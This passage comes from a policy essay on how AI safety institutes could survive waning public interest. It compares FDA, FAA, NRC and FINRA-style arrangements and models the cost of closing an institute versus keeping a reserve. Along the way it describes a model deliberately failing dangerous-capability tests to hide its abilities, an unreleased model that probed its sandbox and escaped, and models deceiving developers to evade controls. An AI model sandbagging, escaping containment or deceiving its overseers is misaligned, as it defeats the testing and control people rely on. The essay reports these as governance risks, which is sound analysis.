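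| Grants for research on alignment | UK AISI | Would probably shrink |

CAISSI has already moved most of its stated mandate into work that would continue if public interest faded. It would therefore have fewer programmes to lose than UK AISI, which started a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025. But if the risk remained, UK AISI would have more of the knowledge its government needed.

The two kinds of work also overlap more than the table shows. Suppose a model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately fails a question about making a pathogen. A biologist who trusts the answer will report that the model is harmless. To catch the error, the institute needs someone who can tell whether a model is hiding an ability, a skill that comes from studying misalignment. CAISI's search for covert behaviour in foreign systems requires much the same skill.

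European rules would keep some of this work going even if the public lost interest. The EU's code of practice for developers of the most advanced models names loss of control as one of four risks they must assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires these developers to assess serious risks, and the AI Office has to enforce that requirement.

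## Which arrangements would work for AI institutes

The American and British institutes have no such legal backing, but they could copy arrangements that supported the FAA, FDA, NRC and NIST. Each arrangement depended on particular conditions, and AI meets some of them much better than others.

### What an analogy can show

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics often object that the two technologies differ too much, because AI is software, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and outsiders struggle to monitor it. Hatz replies that such differences can make the comparison useful by explaining why a policy would fail. Many of the works express doubt, for example, that an international agency could inspect AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects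 nuclear material, because software is much harder to track.

A comparison cannot prove that an arrangement would work, because nobody can rerun nuclear history without the NRC to see what difference it made. Hatz found that publications on domestic safety rules were fairly optimistic about adapting proven systems. Several of them cover the FAA and the NRC, which survived, so they provide little evidence of how often similar designs failed.

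It is safer to ask what made each arrangement work and whether AI meets that condition.

| Arrangement | Condition that made it work | Does AI meet it in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Opponents could not pass a repeal, and Congress kept paying | It could; this depends on politics more than technology |
| User fees | Companies needed the agency's permission to sell or operate | Not in the United States or Britain |
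| Approval power | The regulator could define the product, test for known harms and detect evasion | Partly |
| Measurement services | Many users benefited quickly from a reference they trusted | Many possible users, but immature methods |
| In-house experts | Interesting work made up for lower pay, and staff kept practising | Partly, but the pay gap is very wide |
| Near-miss reporting | People could report safely, and someone acted on the reports | Many events, but too few developers for anonymity |
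| Separate investigator | It could demand evidence and had no part in the decisions it examined | Not without a new law |

A statute is the easiest of these arrangements for AI institutes to copy, because laws are hard to repeal whatever the agency works on, but a statute would not guarantee funding.

### Approval before release

Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA's reputation, has examined whether the agency's methods would suit AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product before taking the next step, and the regulator can veto that step based on the results. The veto makes companies test more thoroughly than they otherwise would.

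AI meets one of their conditions fairly well. Only a handful of companies can build the most advanced models, and the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. Cheaper training methods could change that.

An AI regulator would have more trouble than the FDA defining what it is approving. A drug is a particular molecule that stays the same after approval. A developer can retrain an AI model, and a customer can connect it to new tools, so its risks may change within weeks of a test. The regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval. The FAA has the same problem with modified aircraft, but aircraft change much more slowly.

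Drug reviewers also know most of what can go wrong. For example, they have studied liver damage for decades and can estimate its probability from trials. AI testers, by contrast, mostly look for dangers someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not test for a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well during tests but differently afterwards.

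Even a good test before release could come too late. An unapproved drug on a shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone, but an unreleased model can be stolen or cause trouble inside the company. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, then broke out and posted a result online. A veto over releases would not have prevented this, which is why Carpenter and Ezell also discuss approval for large training runs and data centres.

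Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. They expect governments to learn from other forms of AI regulation and from better tests. But even with good tests, the power to block a release would not settle what happens afterward. They cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research.

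Anthropic prefers the FAA as a template. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests. Anthropic (2026) proposed detailed rules in June. They would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The tests would cover four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator to review its models and its own risk assessment.

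The thresholds make clear which companies the rules cover, and the list of dangers gives testers somewhere to start. But Anthropic acknowledges that the independent evaluation industry is not yet mature.

It also leaves open how much power the agency should have. Under one option, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a developer's or evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of a model's risk. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company for political reasons. But if the developer and the evaluator both missed a danger, government engineers who noticed it would have no direct grounds to stop the release. This limit would make the agency much weaker than the FAA.

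Anthropic's ideas for choosing evaluators improve on the FAA's system of delegation. Government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and a common industry fund could pay them. Under the FAA's system, Boeing's designees depend on Boeing for their pay and promotion.

OpenAI published a different plan the same month, in which the evaluator could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the plan for giving much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on the thresholds, measurement methods and evaluators it depends on. The shortage of good methods and evaluators would be a problem for any approval system introduced now.

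A narrow veto would therefore be easier to justify than a general one. It could begin as a power to delay a release while the institute repeats tests it already knows how to run, such as those for cyberattack skills. Even this would need a law, which would be hard to pass in a quiet period.

### An industry-funded body like FINRA

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body that would start with voluntary testing. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. The firms pay for FINRA, and it answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's proposal with Amodei's, which is for an agency that could block releases from its first day.

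Developers would share their most advanced models with the body Hassabis proposes up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. Industry would supply most of the money, so the body could afford expensive staff and computing.

The arrangement is weakest while it is voluntary. Brokerage firms pay FINRA because the law generally requires those that deal with the public to belong to it. An AI company could leave, and very few others would remain to cover the loss. If three companies pay $30 million each and one leaves, the other two must pay $45 million each to keep the same budget. By comparison, when one of 94 reactors closes, the NRC has to raise the others' annual fees by only about 1%.

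FINRA's own record is mixed. Kahn reports that a former head of enforcement thought its fines were too low to change the behaviour of some large firms. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. The consultancy SLCG, which advises law firms in securities cases, thought at least 13 firms deserved the label.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, see a closer parallel in credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. Nguyen used to be the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. The three would not let industry money fund decisions about what counts as safe, and would have companies pay for shared testing tools instead. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations.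 Companies would commit money and model access for several years in a single agreement, so they could not quietly withdraw either.

Supporters of an outside body also have a reasonable case. The law professor Kevin Frazier argues that government systems are poorly suited to detecting AI risks or judging developers' safeguards, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator controlled by the White House. The concern about White House control is stronger now that the president can probably dismiss the members of most independent commissions. But a body that depends on AI companies for money and access could be just as reluctant to offend them.

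The Trump administration considered a similar regulator in July (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Claims Journal, 2026), but a draft executive order then failed to win enough internal support. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cited a report that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. The body's enforcement powers were still unclear.

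In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts that self-regulation could play a part but says it cannot replace public oversight. The nuclear industry's experience supports this view. INPO, the body that reactor owners set up to check one another, got some of its influence from the NRC's power to shut plants down. The AI companies' body would have no American regulator behind it. Politicians could also use its testing as an excuse to cut the government's institute.

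If a government wants companies to pay for its institute, a levy set by law would be safer than voluntary contributions. Like the tax on airline tickets, it would not depend on how the institute treated any particular company. The law should let the institute spend the money on models already in use. The first drug fees could not be spent on drugs already on the market.

### Staff, pay and secrets

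In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where risks were serious or uncertain, the information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market. Private auditors did more where there were many products to check and the methods were standard.

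They recommend a similar division of work for AI. Government staff would take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could check a company's management and security, and run simpler tests, under public supervision. They estimate that a public body in a market as large as the United States would need hundreds of people, and that a single threat could occupy up to a dozen of them.

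That estimate is very rough. Stein and colleagues scaled staff numbers from other industries to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and they acknowledge that the number of audits may not grow with revenue. They also described what governments do but did not measure how well it works. Even if the estimate is several times too high, the American centre would still have too few staff.

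Recruiting those people would be harder than in aviation or nuclear power, because leading AI companies can pay experienced researchers several times a government salary. Interesting work and early access to new models can partly make up for the difference. Short appointments would suit AI better than nuclear regulation, since experience with old models quickly becomes outdated. But an institute with only short-term staff would depend on people who expected to work for a developer next. Nguyen and colleagues suggest stable careers in evaluation, rules on conflicts of interest, and scholarships in return for public service.

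Secrecy makes the staffing problem worse. Nguyen and colleagues note that evaluators now get access to models at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. An institute with access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies, so it would need secure computers and staff with security clearances. It could not put these in place within a few weeks of a crisis.

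### Measurement with many possible customers

Companies and public services in almost every sector use AI, so an institute has more possible customers than aircraft or reactor specialists could have. A hospital and a bank both need to know whether a model is reliable. They would benefit from a good test straight away, as businesses did from adopting a common encryption standard, even if no catastrophe ever happened.

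NIST built its calibration services on stable physical quantities, but AI has no equivalent. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models soon score so highly on a test that it can no longer distinguish between them, and that testers often don't report the uncertainty in their results. They propose certifying a developer's procedures and continuing checks instead of a single version of a model, and describing early results as provisional.

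Secret test questions can help because developers cannot train a model on the answers. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six developers and 13 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Keeping test items and their weighting private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. The simulation was simplified, so it can only suggest what to investigate. An institute that uses secret tests should still check whether they predict how models perform in real work.

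An institute could also offer a service modeled on NIST's reference materials. It could give private evaluators a model with a planted fault and see how many found it. The results would help customers choose an evaluator, and running the tests would keep the institute's own staff in practice. Each test would show only how well evaluators find one kind of fault, so the institute would need to vary the faults.

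Demand for such services could also come from outside government. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) reports a proposal for annual independent examinations of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards. If the SEC approves standards like these, examiners will need reliable methods, and an institute could supply them without power over the companies.

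### Reports and investigations

Like NASA, which collects pilots' reports, an AI institute without regulatory power cannot punish the people who confess to it. NASA can protect pilots by removing their names, because thousands of people might have written any given report. But there are only a few leading AI developers, so the technical details would often identify the company. Developers would therefore need legal protection more than anonymity, and their employees would need protection from retaliation.

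Anthropic proposes that developers report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days. Its definition covers theft of a model and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI model that escaped from its sandbox hurt nobody, so a developer could argue that it would not have to report a similar escape.

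A useful system would collect such cases. Ortega, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, recommends that developers decide in advance which events they must report. An escape from a test environment could be one of them, even if it did no damage. The institute would also need to know how many hours the models had run, since more escapes might only mean more use. Someone would then have to answer each serious warning by a deadline, which did not happen at Reagan National Airport.

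Serious incidents may need a separate investigator, because an institute that had declared a model safe would be judging its own work. An institute that had never tested the model could investigate it fairly. There may be too few major incidents to occupy a permanent body the size of the NTSB, but a small panel could have the legal power to obtain records and question staff, and could borrow specialists as needed. Developers would also have to preserve activity logs and the exact version of the model involved, because they could otherwise change or delete the evidence.

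### Three possible futures

If alignment proves easy but criminals and hostile states can still misuse AI, an institute could continue most of its work on cyberattacks and weapons. A narrow approval power would make more sense in this case because those dangers are easier to define. The institute would still need a few people who can tell when a model is hiding its abilities. The bigger threat to the institute would be an intelligence agency taking over its work. To stay useful, it would have to supply results that companies, hospitals and foreign governments could see.

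If people stopped worrying about any kind of AI catastrophe, and were right to do so, measurement would be the main work left. A smaller group inside NIST or its British counterpart could do this without a separate institute. The group would probably need public money, as NIST's laboratories do. The government should also keep the old tests and records, which cost little to store.

Concern about AI could also fade and then return, perhaps after a new kind of model appears or an earlier assurance proves wrong. The government would then need people who had tested recent models, working access agreements and secure computers. The NRC's experience suggests that this kind of staff is hard to rebuild. Officials could prepare a law in advance, as the FDA and its allies did before 1962.

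A government would have to decide during the quiet years whether to keep the institute, without knowing which of the last two futures it was in.

### The case for closing

An institute that has lost its original purpose may deserve to close. Agencies can invent work to protect their budgets, and good researchers at a useless institute could do more useful work elsewhere. Congress had good reason to close the Civil Aeronautics Board after deciding that the government should no longer set air fares. A government should also close an AI institute if alignment has proved easy, others can handle misuse, and nobody wants the institute's measurements.

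This argument is much weaker if the need might return. A simple calculation shows what a government would have to believe. Let c be the institute's yearly cost and p the chance in any year that the country needs it again. If it has closed, rebuilding takes d years and costs R. Each year without the institute costs the country L, counting only losses that a working institute would have prevented. Keeping it makes sense if

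c < p(dL + R).

Suppose that the institute costs $80 million a year, rebuilding takes three years and costs $200 million, and each year without it costs the country $1 billion. The break-even probability is

80 / (3 × 1,000 + 200) = 0.025,

or 2.5% a year. At that rate the need would return after 40 years on average, by which time closure would have saved $3.2 billion, exactly the cost of being unprepared. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured most of them. Changing one at a time shows which matter most.

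| Assumption | Break-even yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 2.5% |
| Institute costs twice as much ($160 million a year) | 5% |
| Rebuilding costs twice as much ($400 million) | 2.4% |
| Rebuilding takes one year instead of three | 6.7% |
| Yearly loss is $100 million | 16% |
| Yearly loss is $10 billion | 0.26% |

The yearly loss, L, is the hardest figure to estimate, and together with the rebuilding time it accounts for $3 billion of the $3.2 billion at stake. A bad cyberattack could cost far more than $1 billion, but L would still be small if the institute could have done little to prevent it. L should also include the cost of bad decisions made without good evidence, such as banning a harmless model.

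The probability is also uncertain. The longest gaps between nuclear events in the past fifty years lasted about fifteen years. If AI followed the same pattern, the yearly chance of an event would be around 7%, but there is no strong reason to think it would.

The formula also assumes that the institute stays competent. If it loses half its ability to prevent losses and save rebuilding costs, the break-even probability doubles to 5%. Useful work in quiet years lowers it. If the institute's other services are worth $30 million a year, its net cost is $50 million and the break-even probability falls to about 1.6%.

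### A smaller reserve and regular reviews

A government could also keep a small reserve staff. Suppose this costs $20 million a year, the amount the House bill would authorise for the American centre. If the reserve shortened rebuilding to one year and halved the cost to $100 million, the expected yearly costs would be as follows.

| Yearly chance of renewed need | Close ($ million) | Keep a reserve ($ million) | Keep the full institute ($ million) |
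|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32 | 31 | 80 |
| 2.5% | 80 | 47.5 | 80 |
| 10% | 320 | 130 | 80 |

With these figures, the reserve is cheapest when the yearly chance is between about 1% and 5.5%. A range that wide makes a reserve attractive to a government unsure of the risk. But the reserve would save two years only if its staff could still do the work. For that, they would need to test several new models a year, including for misalignment, and keep their access agreements and secure computers in use. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts whom a public body could call on quickly. Joint exercises would show whether those experts were available.

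Governments could use regular reviews to decide when to move between a full institute and a reserve. The House bill's expiry date is a sunset clause, which ends a body or programme unless legislators renew it. Under such a clause, supporters must explain why the institute is still worth its cost, but a distracted legislature could also close it by doing nothing. That is a serious risk for an institute that, unlike the FDA, has no companies pressing for renewal.

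A better rule would cut the institute to a reserve if legislators missed the deadline and require a separate vote to close it. Outside experts should carry out the review, because the institute's staff have an interest in finding more danger and developers in finding less. The reviewers would need access to incident reports and unreleased models, and should publish in advance what evidence would justify cutting the institute or expanding it again.
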